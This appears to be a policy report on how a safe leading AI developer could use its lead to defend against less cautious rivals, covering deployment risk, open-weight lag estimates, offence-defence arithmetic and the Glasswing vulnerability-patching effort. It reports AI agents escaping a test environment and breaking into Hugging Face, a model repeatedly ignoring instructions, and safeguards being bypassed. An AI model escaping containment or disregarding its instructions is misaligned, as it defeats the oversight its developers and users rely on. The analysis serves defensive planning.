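# How a safe leading AI project could protect the world from less cautious projects: defence, deterrence, coordination and human resilience

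## What problem does a safe leading AI project face?

The deployment problem is how a developer should decide when and how to build and use a very powerful AI system while unsure how safe it is and how close other developers are to having their own. Holden Karnofsky, who has since joined Anthropic, one of the companies that now face the problem, posed it in a series of essays in 2022. *Racing through a minefield* (Karnofsky, 2022) compares the developer's position to a race across mined ground, where a single mine could endanger all the racers. A racer who goes too fast may set off a mine, but going too slowly may leave someone less cautious to do so.

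Suppose a company or state programme (the "leading project") has the most capable AI systems in the world and good reason to think they are safe. Other developers are close behind and take fewer precautions (the "less cautious projects"). The "lead" is the time between the leading project reaching some capability and another project reaching it. The leading project's problem is how to use that time to limit the harm the others might cause.

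### Action risk and inaction risk

In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, Karnofsky (2022) worked through the problem using a fictional company, Magma. Magma expects that within a year it will develop transformative AI, meaning systems that could together do most of the work that advances science and technology. It has between six months and two years before there is much chance of anyone else deploying such systems.

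If Magma goes ahead, it faces what Karnofsky calls action risk. Magma trains its systems on many kinds of task by rewarding behaviour that looks good to a human supervisor. A system trained this way may learn an aim that Magma never intended, and Magma may not notice, because punishing bad behaviour can teach a system to behave well only while someone can stop it. Karnofsky thought free access to the internet could be enough for such a system to break loose, if it used security holes to spread copies of itself and manipulated people into helping.

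So Magma's managers might decide not to build anything that dangerous. They then face inaction risk, the risk that another developer deploys transformative AI anyway. That developer may well be less careful than Magma, since it kept going where Magma stopped.

Deploying lowers the total risk of catastrophe only if *a* + (1 − *a*)*r₁* < *r₀*, where *a* is the chance that Magma's own deployment ends in catastrophe, *r₀* is the chance that another project causes one if Magma holds back, and *r₁* is that same chance if Magma deploys and uses its systems to protect people. If, for illustration, *a* were 2% and *r₀* were 20%, Magma would have to bring *r₁* below about 18.4%. But *r₁* may not be lower than *r₀* at all, because a deployment can show rivals what is possible and spur them on, and a thief who copies the trained model can give it to someone reckless. If Magma's systems really are safe,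 *a* is close to zero, and the remaining problem is how to get *r₁* as far below *r₀* as possible.

Inaction risk is also a convenient argument, because every project can tell itself that the others are worse. Karnofsky considered the extreme case, in which a developer deploys a system with a real chance of causing catastrophe because others are about to deploy something more dangerous. He wanted a high bar for that decision because he thought any actor would tend to believe the world is better off if it acts first.

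### The phase in which the leader is safe and others are not

Karnofsky divided Magma's story into three phases. In the first, nobody has AI that is both transformative and reliably safe. Magma works on safety, guards its systems against theft, explores deals with competitors, and shares evidence about how real the danger is. The second phase begins when Magma has systems that are both powerful and reliably safe, but less cautious projects might still deploy dangerous ones. The third begins once that threat is very low everywhere, and the main worry becomes people who misuse AI systems that work as intended.

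The question of how a safe leader protects the world belongs to the second phase, which has no sharp boundary with the first. Karnofsky disliked talk of "solving" alignment (getting an AI system to do what its developers intend) because he did not expect anyone to solve it at a single moment. A developer gains confidence in particular systems used in particular settings, and then has to establish it again for more capable ones. A company can therefore be in the second phase with the model it sells and in the first with the model it is training.

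Karnofsky grouped some of the ways Magma could use safe systems under "defense/deterrence/hardening". Safe systems could find and patch the security holes that dangerous systems would otherwise exploit. Magma could give companies and governments tools for spotting dangerous activity. A dangerous system that tried to make money or gain influence would have to compete with safe ones doing the same work, which might lower its chances of success enough that it never tried. Other uses address the source of the danger. Magma could speed up safety research and share the results with competitors, or design ways for projects to monitor each other without revealing trade secrets. It could also help a government enforce rules on AI development, though Karnofsky said this use "brings many concerns of its own".

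Hardening depends on Magma's safe systems, together with the people and resources behind the safety effort, being at least as powerful in total as the less safe systems that others might deploy. Karnofsky called this a moving target. Each round of defence gives Magma time to build better safe systems, which then have to hold off the next round of dangerous ones.

Karnofsky also gave reasons why the safe side might fall behind, or might stay ahead and still fail to prevent a catastrophe. Safety methods that work on today's systems may stop working on stronger ones. Less cautious projects may put in more resources and pull ahead. The offence–defence balance, which is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with preventing an attack, may also favour attackers so heavily that dangerous systems do catastrophic damage even when safe ones have several times the resources. *AI offense defense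 balance in a multipolar world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that defensive AI has to obey the law, unlike hostile AI, and that an attacker who wins outright in one domain may be able to break the defences in all the others. Karnofsky looked to governments, advised by an international agency, to suppress dangerous projects by drastic means if defence fails.

### What harm could another project do?

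"Harm from less cautious projects" covers three different things, and a remedy for one can be useless against another.

The project's users may cause harm with its AI system. For example, a criminal might use it to break into a hospital's network. This is misuse, which is harm done while the system works as its user intends.

The project, or the government behind it, may misuse the system. Either could keep the best version for its own staff or intelligence service and use it to attack other countries or seize power at home. Rules about which customers get access don't prevent this, because they don't restrict use by the project or its government.

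The remaining possibility is loss of control, in which the AI system pursues aims that its developers did not intend, and they cannot stop it. A hurried training run can cause this even if nobody means any harm.

Karnofsky's second phase is mainly about loss of control. He discussed misuse briefly, called the topic relatively unexplored, and left most of it to the third phase. Misuse has since become the more immediate problem. When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing in April 2026, giving selected firms early use of its hacking-capable model Claude Mythos, it warned that such abilities would soon spread "potentially beyond actors who are committed to deploying them safely". OpenAI also restricts its strongest cyber models. Both companies' limits support the hardening Karnofsky described, in this case against human attackers. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează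 cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian account of reporting by WIRED, describes the limits as a way to give defenders time to find and repair flaws before the same abilities are widely available.

Not every measure works equally well against human misuse of AI and loss of control. Patching a security hole works equally well against a thief and a runaway AI system. Sharing safety research helps more against loss of control. If Magma teaches a rival how to make a model follow instructions reliably, the rival is less likely to lose control of that model, but a user can still instruct it to rob a bank. Threats help more against misuse, because a human attacker can fear prison. Against loss of control, threats are useful only if they target developers before an accident.

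One model can pose more than one of these dangers. The security research firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI, on 13 simulated multi-stage cyberattacks. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the model completed 3 of them at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded from an openly available model. In separate tests, it repeatedly ignored instructions. This is much less serious than escaping its developer's control, but if a user directs such a model to attack a target, it may do more than the user asked.

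### A rival three months behind

Suppose Magma has a model that can find unknown software flaws and chain them together into a break-in, and it lets only vetted customers use the model. A rival three months behind then announces an open-weight release of a model with the same ability. Anyone will be able to download that model's trained parameters, run it and alter it, and the rival will not be able to take it back.

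Something close to this has already happened. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert (2026) judged that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had crossed the capability threshold that Mythos marked in April. People disagree about how much damage will follow. Lambert had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos itself had been released openly. After a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October 2026, he mostly stood by this, but nervously, and he was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. His best point is that finding a flaw is only one of several steps in an attack. The research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox, but a criminal would still have to put such a page where people would come across it.

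Magma has four broad methods for dealing with its rival's plan, and each tries to change something different.

Direct defence means measures that make an attack less likely to succeed, whoever launches it. Magma would spend the three months using its own model to find software flaws, report them to the software's maintainers, and help get the fixes installed. When the rival publishes its model on schedule, the people who download it would then find fewer flaws to exploit. OpenAI was finding and reporting flaws in this way in November 2026. The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* reports OpenAI's own count of 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated high severity, and adds that Mozilla had begun releasing fixes.

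Some attacks will get through anyway. Resilience is the ability of people and institutions to resist harm, keep working during it and recover afterwards. For example, a hospital is less likely to have to turn patients away if it can run on paper for a week and restore its records from a backup that the attacker cannot reach. To reduce the damage from each successful attack, Magma would work with hospitals and banks, and hardly at all with the rival.

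Magma, or more plausibly a government, would try to deter people from deciding to go ahead with the release, or with the attacks that might follow it. It could do this by making them unlikely to succeed (deterrence by denial) or by threatening penalties (deterrence by punishment). Good patching also deters by denial, provided that attackers know about it. Punishment is much easier to threaten before publication, when the target is one company, than afterwards, when the targets are thousands of anonymous downloaders.

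Coordination means reaching agreements that slow or change what others do. In this case, Magma would try to change the release itself. The rival might agree to wait six months, remove the model's hacking ability, or give software maintainers the model before anyone else, perhaps in exchange for Magma's safety research. How hard this is depends on what the rival wants. Karnofsky, interviewed in July 2025 by the podcast host Robert Wiblin, strongly rejected the common description of AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every developer would like to slow down but none dares to do so alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise that each side could check might be enough, but a rival that is glad to race needs a reason to stop, which reassurance about Magma will not provide.

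It is also unclear whether Magma should want to stop the release. Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international business, says that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition". But defenders can use them too. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Hugging Face defended itself with open models because it could not get access to sufficiently capable frontier ones, according to a software executive in Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*. Delaying the release to keep the model from attackers would also keep it from defenders like Hugging Face.

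### What the case takes for granted

The story of Magma and its rival depends on three assumptions: the leader is safe, it is ahead, and it knows roughly what other projects are doing. Each assumption is tested in the sections that follow.

The Hugging Face break-in casts doubt on the assumption that the leading project is safe, since the agents that got loose belonged to one of the leading developers. A leader can also be technically safe but unfit to hold the power that some of these methods require.

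A leading project may be only slightly ahead. Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks*, a later plan from an AI safety organisation, borrows the name Magma for a company that is merely "within a few months of the frontier" as of early 2025 and is unsure how hard safety will be. The lead can also be small in cyberattack capability. The evaluation company Vals tested models on breaking into simulated corporate networks, and Mediafax reports that OpenAI's restricted GPT-6 Sol Daybreak met about 81% of the objectives and an open-weight DeepSeek model 73%. The gap was wider on the harder of the two scenarios, where the attacker had to pass through one organisation's network into another's. There the OpenAI model met 27 of 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model 21.

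Magma knows its rival's plans because the rival announced them. A project building the same model for its own government would have no reason to do that. Magma would still have one good source of information, its own model, because a rival three months behind can probably do in three months whatever that model can do today. Magma can use this to work out which capabilities to defend against, but not who will have them or how they intend to use them.

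## How long does a lead last, and when does it favour the defender?

Karnofsky's fictional AI developer, Magma, has a lead of six months to two years. On most tests in 2026, the best closed models were four to eight months ahead of the best open-weight ones. This lead is over developers who train their own models, and it disappears if one of them steals the leading developer's model. Whether a few months are enough depends on how quickly people can develop and install fixes for the weaknesses they discover. If they fix too few, better AI for both attackers and defenders makes them less safe.

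### How a dangerous ability spreads

The slow way to catch up is to wait for training to get cheaper. Each year a dollar buys more computation, and researchers find methods that need less of it for the same result. Pilz, Heim and Brown's *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) models how this affects the gap between large and small developers. In the model, performance depends on the amount invested in a training run multiplied by the useful training each dollar buys. When each dollar buys more, more developers can afford any given level of performance, which Pilz, Heim and Brown call the access effect. But each developer also gets better performance from the budget it already had (the performance effect). A leader that outspends its rival ten to one still has ten times the effective computation after efficiency doubles, so by the time the rival reaches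 the leader's old level of performance, the leader has already passed it.

A rival with 1/*k* of the leader's budget reaches the leader's present level once *E* has grown *k*-fold. If *E* tripled every year, a rival spending a third as much would be one year behind, and one spending a ninth as much would be two years behind. The biggest spender therefore usually meets a danger some time before its rivals do. This could fail if a smaller developer found a much better training method and kept it secret.

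Real rivals have caught up faster than this arithmetic suggests. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scores 148.2 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. GPT-5, which OpenAI had released less than six months earlier, scores 150.0, and the difference is well within the error on either score. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about eleven times as much computation to train, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. With *E* tripling every year, a rival would need more than two years to make up an elevenfold difference, so growth in *E* cannot be the only reason Moonshot caught up so quickly.

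A developer may be able to get a lot more out of a model it already has. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.AI's statement that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, released two months earlier, and that "every gain comes from post-training". Post-training is further training of a finished base model on particular kinds of task. Anyone watching for the training of a new base model would have had no warning of GLM-5.3.

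A rival can also learn from the leader's model without having a copy of it, using a method called distillation. The rival sends the model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. The leader can make this harder by looking for customers who send suspiciously many questions, or by letting very few people use the model. It is hard to know how much distillation helps rivals catch up, because developers that do it have little reason to admit it.

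Once one developer has caught up, it can let everyone else catch up by publishing its model's weights. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for dangerous abilities, lists what a developer gives up by doing this. The developer can no longer monitor use or ban users, and people who have the weights can often easily undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests.

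Z.AI first gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and delayed the launch by two weeks for more safety testing, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests*. These precautions achieved little. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic, a competitor of Z.AI, published the paper, but the result is what one would expect from AISI's list.

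Others can catch up faster by stealing the leader's model or research. A model's weights are a file, and anyone who copies it has the leader's ability the same day, without the filters and monitoring that run on the leader's servers. The thief still needs chips to run a large model, so a state or a rival developer is most likely to benefit. Stolen research ideas help less because the thief still has to train a model, but they shorten the training.

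A lead lasts only as long as a rival needs to catch up by the fastest of these routes. Magma may test its rivals' models, find them six months behind, and plan around that lead without knowing that an intelligence service copied its weights last week. Its lead over that service would then be zero. A project therefore needs to secure its weights to have a lead at all.

### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, based a policy argument on the falling cost of training. She distinguished between a government controlling the frontier, meaning whatever the best models can do at the time, and controlling a fixed ability, such as helping a novice hack the power grid. The cost of reaching the frontier keeps rising, so few developers can do it and a government can keep track of them. But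 the cost of reaching a fixed ability, which is all terrorists need, falls quickly once somebody has reached it.

Toner compared this with a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective.

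Toner was answering a nonproliferation strategy proposed by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, which calls for tracking advanced chips, securing the weights of dangerous models, and building safeguards into AI systems. She was open to each of these measures but objected to the goal of keeping a given ability from malicious people indefinitely. She proposed instead making the most of the adaptation buffer, the period when a dangerous ability exists at the frontier but is not yet widely available. During this period, defenders know what is coming and have a limited time to prepare, for example by helping utilities rework their security or by stockpiling protective equipment.

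A government or a developer can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of an ability, and Toner considered modest delays worthwhile. Researchers can also lengthen it by forecasting the ability before any model has it, so that preparation starts sooner.

Toner's case depends on whether people can use the time to build a defence. If they can, a year's delay may be very valuable, but otherwise it only postpones the harm. Someone who thinks there is no defence against engineered diseases therefore has a reason to want access restricted for much longer, even if the controls are imperfect. Toner admitted that a buffer might be too short or the adaptations too hard. She also limited her argument to misuse, because people have long experience of adapting to the misuse of powerful tools but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves.

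The buffer has turned out shorter in one respect than she suggested. She wrote that an ability often takes only a couple of years to get from a world-class computing cluster to a gaming chip in a laptop. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match frontier performance within a year. She also worried that someone would find a way to make models already in circulation much better at hacking. GLM-5.3 comes close to that case, because Z.AI improved its hacking ability by further training the base model behind GLM-5.2, which was already public. However, Z.AI has staff and chips that a criminal gang lacks.

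### How long the lead is now

Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged the best models in the world by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the open-weight model with the highest index score and looked back for the latest date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. To allow for error in the scores, it recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. An open model counted as having caught up with an earlier model if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples.

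That 5% rule favours the open models. When Epoch AI required an open model to score higher than the closed model, the gap grew to six months. It may be larger still. Epoch AI warns that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though it adds that private tests may exaggerate the gap if they run open models through outside hosting companies that degrade them. The comparison also omits unreleased models, and closed developers don't always release their best ones.

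Because a general score may not reveal a dangerous speciality, AISI tested hacking alone in July 2026. It gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and also had them attack simulated corporate networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. Overall, AISI put the open models' lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The simulated networks had no active defenders. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to maximise their performance.

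The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which does similar testing for the US government, compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with the frontier (CAISI, 2026) and later matched GLM-5.2 with particular American models (CAISI, 2026). The Straits Times reports the US government's estimate for GLM-5.3. Barry scored GLM-5.3 on a cyber-only version of Epoch AI's index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

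| Source | Open-weight model | What the tests covered | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | the best on each day | many benchmarks | 4 (6 on the stricter rule) |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | general ability | about 8 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | hacking | 4–7 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | general ability; hacking | about 6; about 4 |
| The Straits Times, on the US estimate | GLM-5.3 | leading US systems | about 4 |
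| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | hacking | 6–7 |

The estimates for GLM-5.3 differ by two or three months, which is a lot when the lead may be four months. A leader planning its defences should probably use the low estimate, because finishing late would harm it much more than finishing early.

An average also hides how uneven progress is. When AISI published its range, it cautioned that open models might not repeat the large jump that Claude Mythos had made in April. GLM-5.3 arrived four months after Mythos, and The Straits Times reports that in Anthropic's tests it produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, against 14% for Mythos. Closed models had improved further by then. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt to break into Zero Energy, a hardened network built by AISI. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2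 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. The median cost of a successful run was $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

The leading project may not be ahead on some tasks. The security firm A Security had seven models look for planted flaws in web applications, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of them per run, more than any closed model. Each confirmed flaw cost $0.81 to find, compared with at least $9.54 for the closed models. The evidence is limited, because the company tested the models inside its own product, ran each one three times and included no Anthropic model. Still, a leader that is months ahead at breaking into whole networks may only match its rivals at finding the simpler flaws that would be enough for many criminals.

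All these figures measure the time from one release to another, but a model can help or do harm before its release. Magma can start using a new model for defence before selling it, which makes its real lead longer. However, a rival can lose control of a model, or the rival's government can misuse it, before anyone outside has heard of it. The lead against those dangers is shorter than the table suggests, and no outside tester can measure it.

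### The timing test

A lead protects people from a particular weakness if

*t*(find) + *t*(remedy) + *t*(install) < *L*,

where *L* is the lead and the terms on the left are the time to find the weakness, the time to produce a remedy, and the time to put it in place. Suppose Magma has thirteen weeks. Its model finds a flaw in hospital software after two weeks, the maintainers need four to write and check a fix, and hospitals need eight to install it. The total is fourteen weeks, so some hospitals are still exposed when the rival's model comes out.

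The leader's AI helps most with finding weaknesses. Fasano and colleagues credit Project Glasswing with finding more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But the leader has to rely on everyone else to install the fixes, and measured repair rates, covered in the next section, are less encouraging. Physical defences against disease can take even longer to put in place.

How long a fix takes to arrive depends on the machine. A browser that updates itself may get one within days, while a hospital scanner that its owner can't take offline may never get one. A useful measure of whether a lead was long enough is therefore the share of exposed people whom the fix has reached by the time the lead runs out.

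Defenders can start preparing before the leader's model is ready. If they learn from a forecast a year ahead that hacking will get much easier, they can use that year, which is longer than most leads, to make offline backups and replace old equipment, even without knowing which flaws the model will find. This is why Toner cared about forecasting.

Publishing a fix can also use up the lead. The change to the code shows an attacker where the flaw was, and anyone who hasn't yet received the update is still vulnerable. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3 used public Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. An attacker doesn't need a model as good as Magma's to exploit such a flaw. However far ahead Magma is, the update has to be installed before an attacker can work backwards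 from the fix.

### When better search helps the attacker

Suppose the lead has run out and both sides have equally good AI models. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe studied what happens when both sides of a conflict invest more. In their simple mathematical models of ground invasion and cyberattack, further investment by both sides favours the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high.

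When an attacker and a defender each have only a few soldiers along a long border, the defender leaves gaps that the attacker can walk through. These gaps close as both sides add soldiers, until the defender can cover the whole border. Similarly, when both sides search software for flaws only a little, they rarely find the same ones, so most of what the attacker finds is still unfixed. As both come closer to searching everywhere, the defender finds nearly everything the attacker does.

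The defender also has to repair what it finds. A small calculation, made for this report, shows how much depends on that. Suppose a program has *N* flaws. Attackers and defenders each independently find a share *p* of them, and defenders repair a share *f* of those they find. Attackers find *Np* flaws, of which defenders have repaired a share *fp*. The attackers are left with

*Np*(1 − *fp*)

usable flaws. For *N* = 100:

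| Share each side finds (*p*) | All repaired (*f* = 1) | Half repaired (*f* = 0.5) | A tenth repaired (*f* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 37.5 | 47.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 49.5 | 81.9 |

If defenders repair every flaw they find, the number of usable flaws rises from 9 to 25 and then falls back to 9, the pattern Garfinkel and Dafoe described. If defenders repair only a tenth of the flaws they find, the number rises from about 10 to about 82 and never falls.

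The formula's slope is *N*(1 − 2*fp*), so exposure rises with *p* until *p* = 1/(2*f*) and falls after that. Because *p* is a share, it can't exceed 1. If *f* is below one half, the turning point is above 1, so any improvement in search by both sides increases exposure. Even at *f* = 0.8, both sides have to find 62.5% of the flaws before better search begins to help the defender.

This assumes that both sides search equally well, that all flaws are equally harmful and equally likely to be found, and that programmers add no new ones. It also assumes that attackers learn nothing from the repairs, which Lee's result contradicts. The assumption that the two sides search independently is probably too pessimistic for the defender. If they use similar models, they will tend to find the same flaws, so the defender's repairs will remove more of the flaws the attacker has found.

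The formula also gives neither side a head start. Suppose the defender has one, and can find 90% of the flaws while attackers can still find only 10%. The attackers then hold 1 usable flaw if defenders repair everything they find, and about 9 if they repair a tenth of it. When the attackers catch up and also find 90%, these numbers rise to 9 and 82. The lead protects people while it lasts because attackers can't find much. Afterwards only the repairs still protect them, so a leader that spends its lead finding many flaws but doesn't get them fixed has gained very little.

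### The attacker needs only one way in

Counting flaws may still overstate how secure the defender is. A bank with 9 open flaws is better off than one with 82, but a single flaw may be enough to rob it. The defender must secure everything against an attacker who has to succeed only once. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* calls this the "many-to-one" problem and says it has often given attackers the advantage.

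The usual reply is that a well-built network has layered defences, so exploiting one flaw gets an attacker past only one of them. If three independent layers each stop 70% of the attempts that reach them, only 2.7% of attempts succeed. Seen this way, the asymmetry favours the defender, who has to catch the attacker at only one step. In AISI's 32-step attack, GLM-5.2 kept pace with a stronger model up to step 11 and then stalled.

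Cheap AI weakens this reply, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 2.7% chance of success, an attacker who makes a hundred independent attempts has about a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. Layered defences stop a persistent attacker only if somebody notices the early failures and shuts the attacker out. Zero Energy, for example, had single sign-on, endpoint protection, encrypted or signed internal traffic and a dedicated workstation for administrators, and the two newest OpenAI models still got through. But it had no security team watching, AISI had switched off one of Windows' main protections for technical reasons, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The result is therefore little evidence of whether the models would have got past people who were looking for them.

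Attackers can also ignore the law, while each legal form the post considers that a defensive AI might take has limits. A private security company may have few legal options outside its clients' own systems. Police have to wait for a crime and can't act outside their own country. An army can go further, but the other country may treat that as an act of war. A hostile system can spread to any server it can break into and pay people with stolen money.

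These limits matter most when a defender chases an attacker across other people's machines, and less when it repairs its own, which is legal and can be done in advance. Lawful defenders can also work openly with governments and with the owners of the systems they protect, but they need the owners' consent. Magma can't patch a hospital's server without the hospital's permission, and getting permission adds to the time it takes to install the patch.

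People disagree about whether scale helps attackers or defenders more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says that a system which stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic, Papadatos, calls that overstated, because a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Delangue's claim holds for any defence that one supplier can update for all its customers, such as a browser, but Papadatos is right about whatever each hospital has to change for itself.

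Layers of defence in one domain don't protect another. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* rates cyber conflict as moderately favouring the attacker and biological conflict as strongly favouring the attacker, though it describes these ratings as speculative. A leader that used its entire lead to secure software could pass the timing test there and still leave people exposed to an engineered disease.

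## Can the leader get software fixed before others can attack it?

Project Glasswing shows how much software a leader can get repaired during its lead. From April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that build or maintain widely used software, but not to the public. They included Apple, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the Linux Foundation, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026). They had roughly four months to repair their code before the open-weight GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos's hacking ability.

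### One flaw, from discovery to repair

wolfSSL is an open-source library that other programs use to encrypt their connections. Billions of devices run it, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update that the company published on 22 May. When such a device connects to a bank, the bank's server presents a certificate, which is a signed digital document confirming who owns the site, and wolfSSL checks the signature. Mythos found a flaw in this check and wrote an attack that forged certificates. A criminal could have used it to run a fake bank website that customers could not tell from the real one.

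Anthropic uses the word "candidate" for a flaw that only the model has reported. Someone at Anthropic or at one of six outside security firms then has to reproduce the problem, judge how serious it is, and check that nobody has already fixed it. They write a detailed report and send it privately to the maintainers, the people who look after the code. By convention, the finder keeps the details private for 90 days or, if a patch comes sooner, for about 45 days after the patch, so that users have time to update.

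For each finding that it has reported or plans to report, Anthropic also publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from the full description. Nobody can work out the description from the hash, but when Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the description hasn't changed.

wolfSSL's maintainers have released a fix, and the flaw now has an entry, CVE-2026-5194, in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. (Each entry is called a CVE, for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures.) A router that contains the old library is still vulnerable, though. Its manufacturer has to build the new version into the router's own software and send that out, and the owner has to install it. On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers release a fix, whether or not anyone has installed it. Its figures therefore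 don't show how many devices are safe.

### How much did Glasswing fix?

In the first month of searching their own code, the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws, including 400 of that severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 using an older Claude model.

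Anthropic separately scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, where repairs came much more slowly. By 22 May, Mythos had flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. The outside firms and Anthropic had assessed 1,752 of these 6,202. They judged 90.6% to be real flaws, but only 62.4% to be as serious as Mythos had rated them. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. It had confirmed another 827 but not yet reported them.

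*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the totals for flaws of every severity on the same day. It also gives the November figures.

| Open-source scans, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the well-known security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) thought there was "something fishy" about the May data. He could not see why maintainers had patched so few flaws, and he objected to Anthropic's withholding the details and asking everyone to trust it. The published hashes partly address his concerns, because they will eventually let outsiders check Anthropic's reported findings.

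VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, gave the harshest assessment in November. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examines the ledger, Anthropic's public list of hashes. Of 37,966 findings, Anthropic had put 7,349 in the ledger and marked 217 as fixed. VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity wrote that this "looks like a staggering failure".

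But the figure of 217 covers only part of the project, because the ledger lists Anthropic's own reports on open-source software and omits what the partners found and repaired in their own code. Mozilla's 271 repairs alone exceed that figure. VulnCheck itself traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic by searching vulnerability records, security advisories and changes to Linux. A CVE doesn't prove that anyone has fixed the flaw, but maintainers usually publish one along with a fix.

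Anthropic's dashboard also shows 629 patches for the same date. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noticed a similar mismatch in September, when the dashboard showed 421 patches and the ledger 202, and suspected that nobody was reviewing the ledger properly. Delay may explain some of the difference, since Anthropic hides most details of a finding until its disclosure period ends. The company had not replied to a request for comment when Poireault (2026) reported VulnCheck's criticism in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

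It is also fairer to compare the fixes with the flaws Anthropic has reported than with all 37,966 candidates, because most of the candidates are a model's claims that no person has checked. Maintainers had patched 6% of the reported flaws by May and 12% by November, which is better than VulnCheck's figures suggest but still very low.

Garrity also misread the ledger's 1,654 duplicates as a sign that other people had found and fixed the flaws while Anthropic was holding them back. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that is the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. So the duplicates are little evidence of what outsiders found or fixed, although they show that Anthropic had been counting many bugs more than once.

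Garrity's criticism about severity was better supported. Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. He also questioned Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of the findings reviewed by outside firms are valid. That percentage includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, so it measures how many findings are real, not how many need repair.

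### Why repairs fall behind

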